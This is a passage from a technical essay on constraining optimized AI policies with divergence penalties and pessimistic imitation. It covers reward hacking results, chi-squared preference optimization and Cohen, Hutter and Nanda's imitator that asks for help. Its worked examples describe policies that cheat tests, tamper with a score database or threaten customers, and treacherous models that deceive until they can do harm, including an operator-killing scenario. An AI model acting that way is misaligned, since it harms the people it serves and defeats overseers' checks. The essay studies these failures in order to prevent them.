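
If a policy is certain to take an action that the imitator takes with a probability of one in a million, its KL divergence from the imitator is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 999,999. Making the action ten times rarer under the imitator adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about ten. KL's penalty therefore grows linearly with the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared's grows exponentially.

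The Rényi divergences connect KL to the cap. For any order α above 1,

D_α(π||β) = [1/(α − 1)] ln E_π[(π/β)^(α−1)]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so limiting it caps that ratio. The divergence never falls as α rises, so the same limit becomes stricter. If the imitator takes an action with probability q, a policy held to a limit of ln 100 can take it with probability at most (100q)^((α−1)/α). For a one-in-a-million action, that maximum is 1% at order 2, 0.1% at order 4 and 0.025% at order 10, compared with 38% under KL and 0.01% under the cap.

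### How much reward a chi-squared limit allows

Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy-tailed rewards, in which mean reward grows without limit while KL shrinks to zero, cannot occur under a chi-squared limit if the reward has a finite variance. Let m be the imitator's mean reward. Because π/β averages 1 under the imitator, subtracting m from the reward changes nothing in this expression for the gain:

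E_π[r] − m = E_β[(π/β − 1)(r − m)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of π/β − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, and that of r − m is the variance of the reward, so

E_π[r] − E_β[r] ≤ √(χ²(π||β) × Var_β(r))

The Pareto reward with tail t^(−3) has a variance of 0.75, so raising its mean by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. The smallest divergence that any policy can achieve this with is about 665, because the bound ignores the fact that density ratios cannot be negative. The policies that Kwa and colleagues construct have much larger chi-squared divergences. As the threshold in their construction rises from 1,000 to a million, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million.

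If the variance is infinite, the bound gives no protection. Suppose the reward has the heavier tail t^(−1.5), which has a finite mean of 3 but infinite variance. The same construction then raises the mean by about 30 with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 when the threshold is a million, and 0.001 when it is ten billion. A higher Rényi order can restore a bound. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, limits the gain whenever the reward raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average. For the t^(−1.5) tail, any order above 3 is enough. A limit of ln 100 at order 4 gives a loose upper bound of 165 on the mean reward.

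The variance bound applies to harm as well as reward. A chi-squared limit therefore restrains average harm even if nobody can recognize the harmful acts, provided the variance of harm in the imitator's behavior is small. A small variance may be harder to establish than a small average. If one email in a million does a million units of harm and the rest do none, the average is 1 unit but the variance is about a million.

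### The best policy under a chi-squared penalty

Suppose the designers subtract (λ/2)χ² from the reward. Giving slightly more probability to a response y then adds r(y) to the expected reward per unit of probability and costs λπ(y)/β(y). At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same number k for every response the policy uses, which gives

π*(y) = β(y) × max(0, r(y) − k) / λ

Here k makes the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio now rises linearly with the reward, not exponentially. If rewards have a range of R, no response can become more than 1 + R/λ times as likely, compared with e^(R/λ) under a KL penalty.

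In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million threat earns 1 more than ordinary behavior. At λ = 0.05, the best policy makes the threat 99.8% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.002% of the time under a chi-squared penalty. At λ = 0.001, the KL penalty offers no practical protection, but the chi-squared penalty still limits threats to 0.1%.

The same λ can restrain a model much more under one penalty than under the other, though. In the earlier programming example, where cheats earned 1.05 and honest solutions 1, cheats make up 94% of accepted programs under KL at λ = 0.01 and 10.5% under chi-squared. But raising λ to 0.109 under KL would reduce the cheats' share to 15%, with 99% of programs still passing. The main practical advantage of chi-squared here is that choosing λ too small does much less damage.

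*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the best policy under a Rényi limit of any order α. This policy has the same form, except that r(y) − k is raised to the power 1/(α − 1). When α is very large, that power is close to zero, so all responses above the cutoff get nearly the same boost and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

### A guarantee about the true reward

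Limiting the proxy's gain does not by itself increase the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) connects the two through a definition of reward hacking. The definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes the true reward with its sign reversed, and the comparison with the base policy excludes policies that are mediocre but still better than the base policy.

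Let ρ be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem is then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

We can see why by splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the variance bound, optimization can raise the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the remainder can contribute at most 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has therefore risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

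The penalty that the theorem recommends depends on the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody can fully observe. Suppose customers' marks correlate at 0.9 with the company's interests over ordinary emails, but one email in a million is a threat that does damage equal to 1,000 times the standard deviation of ordinary emails' value to the company. Including the threats lowers the correlation to 0.64. A sample of 10,000 emails has only about a 1% chance of containing a threat, so the designers would probably measure 0.9 and set the penalty at just over half the recommended strength.

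The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps usually counting for less. The KL penalty in RLHF compares action distributions, which are the probabilities of each action in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had a similar action distribution, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action distributions fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

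An occupancy measure still averages over time. Suppose the imitator sends a threat in one email out of a million, and the assistant sends exactly one threat in every 10,000 emails. The chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures is only about 0.01 if each email counts equally and the state doesn't record earlier emails. The divergence over whole trajectories of 10,000 emails is about 100, because the imitator sends at least one threat in only 1% of them. The occupancy measure therefore suits rewards that add up step by step, but not a catastrophe that needs to happen only once.

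### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, self-driving cars among human drivers earned reward for average speed, although the aim was short commutes. Without a penalty, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy for choosing lockdown levels left out some political costs.
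- In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The exact occupancy measures were too hard to compute, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

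| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action distributions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, action distributions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
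| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |

The choice of distributions to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. In glucose control, neither action-distribution penalty improved on the base policy, while every occupancy penalty did. With action distributions, KL and chi-squared differed by little more than the variation between runs. When the occupancy penalty covered both states and actions, chi-squared beat KL in all four environments tested, though only narrowly in glucose control. When it covered only states, the results were mixed. KL was best in the pandemic simulation, and chi-squared barely improved on the base policy in traffic.

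Each entry uses the coefficient that produced the most true reward. Developers without access to the true reward could not choose a coefficient this way, so the more useful finding may be that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

### What the imitator's data can support

Chi-squared divergence also limits how badly a reward model can mislead a policy. If e is the reward model's error on a response, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

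E_π[|e|] ≤ √((1 + χ²(π||β)) × E_β[e²])

Developers can estimate the mean squared error on the right from the imitator's own responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this inequality to introduce chi-squared preference optimization, a method for learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the density ratio, the new method uses the logarithm plus the ratio itself, which amounts to applying a KL and a chi-squared penalty together. The KL penalty is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which the derivation doesn't allow.

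The guarantee depends on coverage. For any policy π* that one might hope to match, the coverage coefficient is

C = E_π*[π*/β] = 1 + χ²(π*||β)

The method needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to come within ε of that policy's true reward. For ordinary DPO, the number grows instead with the largest coverage coefficient among all the policies that training could produce. But C is very large for a policy that relies on responses the imitator rarely gives. If π* always gives a response that the imitator gives once in a million times, C is a million.

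Huang and colleagues assume that the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference in their true rewards, which have a limited range R. They also assume that the network can represent the best penalized policy and that the implicit rewards are bounded. The best choice of λ depends on C, which developers don't know. The error bound includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if R is 5. If people's preferences don't come from a single reward, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can offer the same kind of guarantee.

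A small example adapted from their paper shows the difference between the penalties. Half of the imitator's emails are decent replies worth 0.5. Two unusual kinds of email each have a probability of one in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other emails are worth 0. The comparisons include neither unusual kind, and the reward model swaps their values. At λ = 0.05, the best policy writes the worthless unusual email 96% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.6% of the time under a pure chi-squared penalty. A larger λ would make the KL policy write less of this email but more of the other worthless ones. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that this problem can remain for every choice of λ.

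They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter language model that summarized online posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. At a standard setting (λ = 0.05 and one pass through the data), the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With λ = 0.005 and four passes, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The new method also stayed much closer to the original model in KL at the same λ, which may explain part of its robustness.

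### Choosing among more responses without getting worse

Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the imitator, so it multiplies the reward model's mean squared error by at most n. If that error is ε² on the imitator's responses, the root-mean-square error on the selected responses is at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, when n is 10,000.

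*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this growth can happen. A larger n helps to find good responses but makes it harder to avoid the reward model's mistakes, and no single n works well for both. Even with the best n, the loss in true reward can be on the order of ε^(2/3) (about 0.046 here) on problems where a better method could achieve a loss on the order of ε (0.01), ignoring constants and logarithms.

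Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples approximately from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty without any training. It

- draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff k,
- draws a new batch and accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds k, and
- returns the first response it accepts.

λ controls how much the method relies on the reward model, and n controls only how accurately it samples. Once n is large enough, drawing more responses cannot push the true reward below a guaranteed level. With the best λ, the loss compared with a policy π* is on the order of √(Cε²), where C is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method must lose about that much on some problems. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, while that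 of the pessimistic method rose and leveled off.

Best-of-n sampling does nearly as well if no response is many times more likely under π* than under the imitator and developers choose n correctly. But the right n depends on the reward model's error for each prompt, which developers usually don't know. Choosing λ well requires the same information, though a larger computing budget doesn't worsen the results of a bad choice.

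### Experiments with Rényi penalties

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* proves that a Rényi limit also keeps the gain in reward finite for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers rewards for which the probability of straying more than t from the mean is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. If θ is below 1, the tail can be heavier than exponential, but it is still lighter than any Pareto tail. For a Rényi divergence of D, the gain is at most

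K × [2^(1/θ) (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2]

where c is a constant that depends on α and θ. All such rewards have a finite variance, so at order 2 and above the variance bound already limits the gain. The new theorem is better for large divergences, because with θ = ½ it grows as the square of D instead of exponentially. For small divergences it is much worse. At order 2 with θ = ½, the constants in the paper allow a gain of about 335K even when D is zero and the policy is identical to the imitator.

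In the first set of experiments, the researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They made the small model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of responses but turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the eighth power. Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and leveled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead gave similar curves for orders 2 and above, but the researchers did not report KL runs with that noise for comparison.

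In the second set, the heavy tails came from the policy's own exploits. The policy attacked a reward model by passing it token numbers directly, without the prompt, so it could earn high scores with sequences that made no sense as text. A separate reward model scored the decoded text. Under the KL penalty, the separate model's score rose and then fell while the attacked model's score kept rising. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then leveled off, and extreme rewards were less common, especially at order 4.

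The contrast supports the theory, but the "true" reward in both sets was another reward model, not human judgment. The researchers used a coefficient of 1 for every order. At the higher orders, a Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so the penalty was heavier as well as different in form. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

### Still measured from the imitator

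Like KL, these penalties cannot distinguish a cheat from an honest solution that earns the same reward. They also treat the imitator's mistakes as acceptable behavior. In the earlier example, the clerks send threats in one email per billion, the imitator in one per thousand, and the optimized policy in one per ten. The policy's chi-squared divergence is then 9.8 from the imitator and about 10 million from the clerks.

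A chi-squared limit does help if the imitator is very accurate. If the imitator's total probability of doing something no clerk would do is 0.0001, a limit of 99 keeps the policy's probability to at most about 10%, compared with 1% under a cap of 100 and 57% under a KL budget of ln 100. The limit also weakens Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues. If recognizing a new event and then optimizing takes 40 extra bits of code, the theorem guarantees only that a policy within this limit can switch to optimizing in about one trajectory out of 105,000, compared with about 17% of trajectories under the KL budget.

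But the theorem's bound of Δ bits on the full optimizer holds for Rényi divergences of every order, because the proof bounds the density ratio itself. A Rényi budget of 28 nats, like a KL budget of the same size, would therefore let the optimizer switch every time in this example.

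## A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

A stricter divergence does not correct the imitator it is measured from. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose changing the imitator, under the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In a Bayes mixture, an action keeps some probability as long as any model with nonzero weight gives it some. The pessimistic imitator, designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

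### The top set

The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps a model ν if

w(ν|h) ≥ α × (the total weight of ν and all models ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The models it keeps are the top set. There can never be more than 1/α of them, because the model ranked nth has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. The imitator then gives each action the probability

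β_α(a|h) = the lowest ν(a|h) of any model ν in the top set

and asks for help with probability η = 1 − Σ β_α(a|h), summed over all actions.

Suppose a customer asks for an unusually large refund, and the imitator has three models of what the clerks would do.

| | Posterior weight | Pay the refund | Ask for a receipt | Pay a stranger's account | Ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
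| Model B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Bayes mixture | – | 0.675 | 0.307 | 0.018 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.01 | – | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps model B, which has 9% of the combined weight of A and B, and drops model C, which has 1% of the total. It then gives each action the lower of the probabilities that A and B predict. These sum to 0.8, so the imitator asks a clerk the remaining 20% of the time.

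Model B alone contributes 0.09 × 0.2 to the Bayes mixture's probability of paying a stranger, so the mixture gives that action a probability of at least 1.8%, whatever model C predicts. A policy certain to pay the stranger therefore has a KL divergence of at most 4.0 nats from the mixture. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, because model A gives the payment zero probability and so the imitator does too.

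But suppose model C was right, and the clerks always ask for a receipt before giving a refund this large. The imitator with α = 0.05 has dropped C, so it pays without asking for one half the time. An optimized policy that always pays without asking is only 0.69 nats from this imitator, but its divergence from the clerks is infinite. With α = 0.01, the imitator would have kept C and never paid without asking for a receipt, but it would have needed a clerk 70% of the time.

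A clerk's answer can permanently settle a disagreement between models. The honest and tampering models described earlier disagree completely once a fault opens the score database. If α is small enough to keep both in the top set, the imitator then gives zero probability to tampering and to leaving the scores alone, so it is certain to ask for help. When a clerk leaves the scores alone, the tampering model's weight falls to zero. This would work even if the tampering model had started with 1,000 times the honest model's weight, as long as the honest model was plausible enough to stay in the top set.

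### From the imitator to the demonstrator

Let τ be the demonstrator's true policy, and suppose that it is in the top set at every step. The lowest of several numbers cannot exceed any of them, so β_α(a|h) ≤ τ(a|h) for every action. Multiplying over steps gives the same inequality for whole sequences. The ratio π/β_α is therefore at least as large as π/τ for every sequence, and averaging the logarithms over what π does gives

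KL(π||β_α) ≥ KL(π||τ)

The imitation error, E_π[ln(β/τ)], is never positive for the pessimistic imitator, though it can be infinite for an ordinary one. Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the clerks.

If the clerks would never tamper with the database, no finite KL budget lets the optimized policy tamper with it. Pessimism also removes the threat from Theorem 1, in which every model has a twin that pursues reward after some new event. A twin in the top set can lower the probability of an action, which makes the imitator ask for help more often, but it cannot raise the probability above what the true model gives.

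The result repairs premise 2 of the safety argument but does not strengthen premise 3. If the clerks would threaten a customer in one period out of a billion, a KL budget of 10 nats still allows the policy to do so in 52% of periods. A cap on the density ratio gives a tighter limit, and the same proof covers it. If π(x) ≤ C β_α(x), then π(x) ≤ C τ(x), so a cap of C = 100 limits the threat to at most one period in ten million.

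The true model has to stay in the top set along the histories that the optimized policy produces. The imitator should therefore update its weights only on actions that the clerks chose, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does, because updating on the policy's actions could distort the weights. Suppose the clerks open half of their emails with "Hello", and the assistant always does. If the imitator updated on the assistant's emails, then after 50 of them the weight of a model that always predicts "Hello" would have grown by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, relative to the true model's.

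### Choosing α

If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight w(τ), the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, consider the reciprocal of its posterior weight. When the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies that reciprocal by ξ(a)/τ(a), where ξ is the mixture of all the models. The average of this factor over the demonstrator's actions is

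Σ τ(a) × ξ(a)/τ(a) ≤ 1

so on average the reciprocal never grows. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value (Ville's inequality). The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, which means that the reciprocal rises from 1/w(τ) to more than 1/α. The chance of that is at most α/w(τ).

If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% risk of losing it, α must be below 10^(−8). But they don't know the true model, so they have to guess its weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can offer no general guidance on this.

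The consequences of guessing wrong came up in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI Alignment Forum post in which Cohen, as michaelcohen, presented the result. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a system that has its own aims and behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue them. For a Bayesian imitator, the concern is a treacherous model, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until a moment when a false prediction would do great harm.

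Koen Holtman, a commenter, imagined ten billion equally weighted models that all agree until a certain moment, when every model except the true one predicts killing the operator. If α is 0.0001, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The models it keeps will then almost certainly all agree, and the imitator will kill the operator without asking for help. This is consistent with the theorem, because α is a million times the true model's weight, and an α below 10^(−10) would have kept the true model. Holtman added that once the operator is dead, requests for help go unanswered. The imitator would eventually learn to do nothing, which would count mathematically as successful imitation.

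### How often it asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true model is on the list, then

E[Σ_t η_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α^(−3) [24/w(τ) + 12]

Here η_t is the probability of asking for help at step t, |A| is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all future time. If the imitator observed every choice the demonstrator made, the squared disagreements between its models would have a finite sum. But it observes a choice only when it asks, which happens with probability η_t, and this extra factor turns the square into a cube.

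Because the sum is finite, the imitator cannot keep asking at a constant rate forever, but it may never stop asking. If η_t fell as 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the assistant would ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million emails and about two million times in its first trillion.

The bound depends heavily on the prior. Since α has to be smaller than w(τ), s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(τ). With only two actions, a prior weight of one in a million and α = 10^(−8), s is about 5 × 10^31. If prior weights halve with each bit of program length, one more bit in the true model's program multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence "disappointing" and don't know whether a better proof would improve it. Designers can lower the bound by first training on a long record of the demonstrator's actions, provided that the record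 raises the true model's weight.

The imitator in their simulation needed far less help than this suggests. It imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she can ask for any of four features, such as a Michelin star. She asks for each one with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. The imitator starts with all 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of her habits. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes, so a client who always wants a star leaves the first time he doesn't get one.

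With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10^50, which is useless because the cubes of 32,768 probabilities cannot add up to more than 32,768.

The models in the simulation also included the true one and were simple enough to list. The theorem covers only an imitator acting on its own. An optimizer kept close to that imitator might seek out unfamiliar situations and need more help.

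### Rare events under the imitator

The pessimistic imitator can make an event somewhat more likely than the demonstrator would. If model A is right about the refund and α is 0.05, the imitator asks for a receipt in 30% of cases. A clerk handles another 20% of cases and asks for a receipt in 30% of those, which adds 6% of all cases. The customer is therefore asked for a receipt 36% of the time, compared with 30% if clerks handled everything. In general, the probability of an action grows by a factor of at most 1 + η at each step, and these factors multiply across steps.

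Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to limit the probability of any bad event B. Let p be its probability over T steps if the demonstrator chose every action. Then the probability that B happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the top set, is at most

T² s / [ln(T² s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + T^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

with s as before. The theorem assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds differently to an action because of who chose it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who commented on Cohen's post, pointed out that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

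The limit approaches zero as p does, so an event the demonstrator would never cause cannot happen under the imitator while the true model remains in the top set. Unlike most earlier theory about imitation, the result doesn't assume that the possible harm has a maximum.

The limit is too weak to be useful for events that are merely unlikely. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 steps, the true model starts with half the weight, and α is 0.005. The limit then guarantees that the imitator causes an event at most 1% of the time only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−199,000). For the travel agent's 32,768 steps, the exponent would be about −10^20.

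Much of this weakness may come from the proof. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it. He was 75% confident the problem lay in his proof technique, not in the algorithm.

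### The argument over treacherous models

Christiano also argued that the number of requests for help must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to 1/w(τ). Suppose there are N equally likely models, of which one is true, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false model predicts a different action and the rest predict the right one. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask about all N. Christiano thought that the true model's prior weight was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make that many requests impossible.

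Cohen agreed about the worst case and said his own bound was worse still, but he found such an arrangement "preposterous" in the real world. Most wrong models would fail to predict even an ordinary email, so each answer from a clerk might eliminate half of them. The survivors would be treacherous models that predict the clerks well and make one harmful error. He expected many of them to err at the same few important moments, and a single answer would eliminate all the models that erred at that moment. The number of requests for help would then depend on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one.

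Christiano thought that this ratio could be enormous. If a good model takes a trillion bits, he wouldn't be surprised if the true one were 100 bits longer than an effective treacherous one. The treacherous model would then have 2^100 (about 10^30) times the prior weight of the true one. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to predict what the clerks would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it generates the subroutine instead of storing it.

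They also disagreed about when treacherous models would deviate. Christiano argued that a competent one would avoid moments when many others deviate, because the imitator would probably ask for help then. Cohen answered that spreading out the errors might exhaust the clerks, but that no single model would gain by sacrificing itself for the others.

Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer requests for help in a simple case with two actions and models that make definite predictions. It assumes that the treacherous models have a combined prior weight of at most m and that the true model's weight is at least some known limit w. Any model with a weight below w is discarded. The imitator acts if all remaining models predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than m. Otherwise it asks for help. This prevents treacherous models alone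 from determining what it does. At first each answer removes about half of the remaining weight, and once little more than m is left, each answer removes at least one model. The imitator makes roughly log(1/m) + m/w requests in total. If m is 1% and w is one in ten thousand, that is a little over 100 requests.

Christiano accepted this for people whose behavior is completely predictable. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of m/w, which would be 10,000 in this example. He still gave a significant probability to m/w being 2^100 or more, which would mean more questions than any number of clerks could answer. Cohen and Hutter later disputed related arguments by Christiano and by Hubinger and colleagues that advanced imitators would threaten human extinction, but someone would still have to find a good estimate of m/w.

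The pessimistic imitator has no measure of harm, so it treats disagreements about whether to offer a voucher exactly like disagreements about blackmail. In a real office, half of the requests might concern questions like the voucher, where a wrong guess would do little damage.

### When every model is slightly wrong

The guarantee requires the clerks' true policy to be one of the models. Cohen argued that this is realistic in theory, because an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates and its models don't have to include the computer it runs on. In the comments on his post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski objected that no realistic model would be right about everything. His example was imitating a woman called Sally, whose opinions about flowers, butter and salt cannot be predicted from one another. Cohen replied that it would be enough if treacherous models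 never got much more weight than the best realistic benign one.

The proof of the transfer result gives this reply some support, because the proof applies to every model in the top set. A policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of each of those models. A model that is wrong about Sally's taste in butter could still rule out blackmail by giving it zero probability.

That model is hard to keep in the top set. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far, but an approximate model loses weight whenever a rival predicts the clerks better. If it starts with the same weight as its best rival and does worse by an average of 0.01 nats per answer, then with α = 10^(−14) it will drop out after about 3,200 answers. A smaller α only delays this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available approximation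 rarely does, but they leave the proof to others.

### When there is no action to take

If the optimized policy must always act without help, it may be unable to stay close to the pessimistic imitator. In the refund example with α = 0.05, it gets closest by scaling up the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 until they sum to one, which gives a divergence of 0.22 nats. If the imitator would ask for help 1% of the time at each of 1,000 tokens, any policy that never asks has a divergence of at least 10 nats. If the imitator would ask with certainty, any policy that never asks has an infinite divergence.

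Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimized policy decline to act too, ideally so that a person can take over. The designers can choose the reward for an interrupted task, and setting it to zero gives the policy an incentive to act whenever its KL budget permits.

Waiting for a person to answer is not always safe. Christiano worried about a correlated failure in which all the well-behaved systems stop at the same time. An event that makes one company's assistant stop and ask for help may well do the same to every other company's, when the people who could answer are busiest.

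### An ideal that nobody can run

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that the imitator is computable if its models are limited to programs that run in linear time. But the number of programs doubles with each added bit of length, so listing them all is infeasible for anything as complicated as a clerk. They say that how to approximate the scheme tractably is an open question, and that no state-of-the-art language model has been trained this way. They report no experiments on this part of their proposal.

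Kosoy noted that merely running a treacherous model could also be dangerous, because the physical side effects of its computation might do harm regardless of how the imitator used its predictions. The best protection she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that the problem was worth noting.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", thought ordinary training was a poor match for the theory. A Bayesian imitator keeps many models and acts only when the plausible ones agree, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, produces a single model. Developers could train several networks and compare them, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly. Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, raised the same worry. If every network in the top set is wrong in the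 same way, the lowest of their predictions is wrong too, and the imitator does not ask for help. Cohen agreed that this could happen and said he claimed to have solved the inner alignment problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

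## Other forms of pessimism and what can be computed

Nobody can list every program that might describe the clerks, but a company could train five networks to imitate them, then give each action the lowest probability that any of the five assigns it. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble like this may be a step toward the pessimistic imitator. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior. A mode is a group of similar hypotheses that together hold a noticeable share of the posterior weight.

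### What an ensemble can miss

Suppose tampering models outweigh honest ones by 1,000 to 1, and training a network amounts to drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior. With a small enough α, the pessimistic imitator keeps both kinds and never tampers. Five trained networks have about a 0.5% chance of including an honest one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000.

Real ensembles probably vary even less. Networks trained the same way share their data, architecture and objective, and differ mainly in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If Mixtral learned from badly formatted transcripts that teachers fall silent, every other network trained on those transcripts would learn the same thing.

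Suppose each of five networks has a 20% chance of assigning too much probability to tampering. If their errors are independent, all five make this error about 0.03% of the time. If the error comes from a flaw in their shared data, all five make it 20% of the time, and using a hundred networks would not help. In the robot experiments of Rudner and colleagues, averaging several networks did not fully prevent overconfidence in unfamiliar situations.

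### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, expect models from different groups or training methods to fail more independently. They propose a way to combine such models that developers can run today. It targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in a picture. The designers have k models and believe that at least s of them are safe, but they don't know which. The method then works as follows:

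1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output. This is the same as drawing from the average of the k models.
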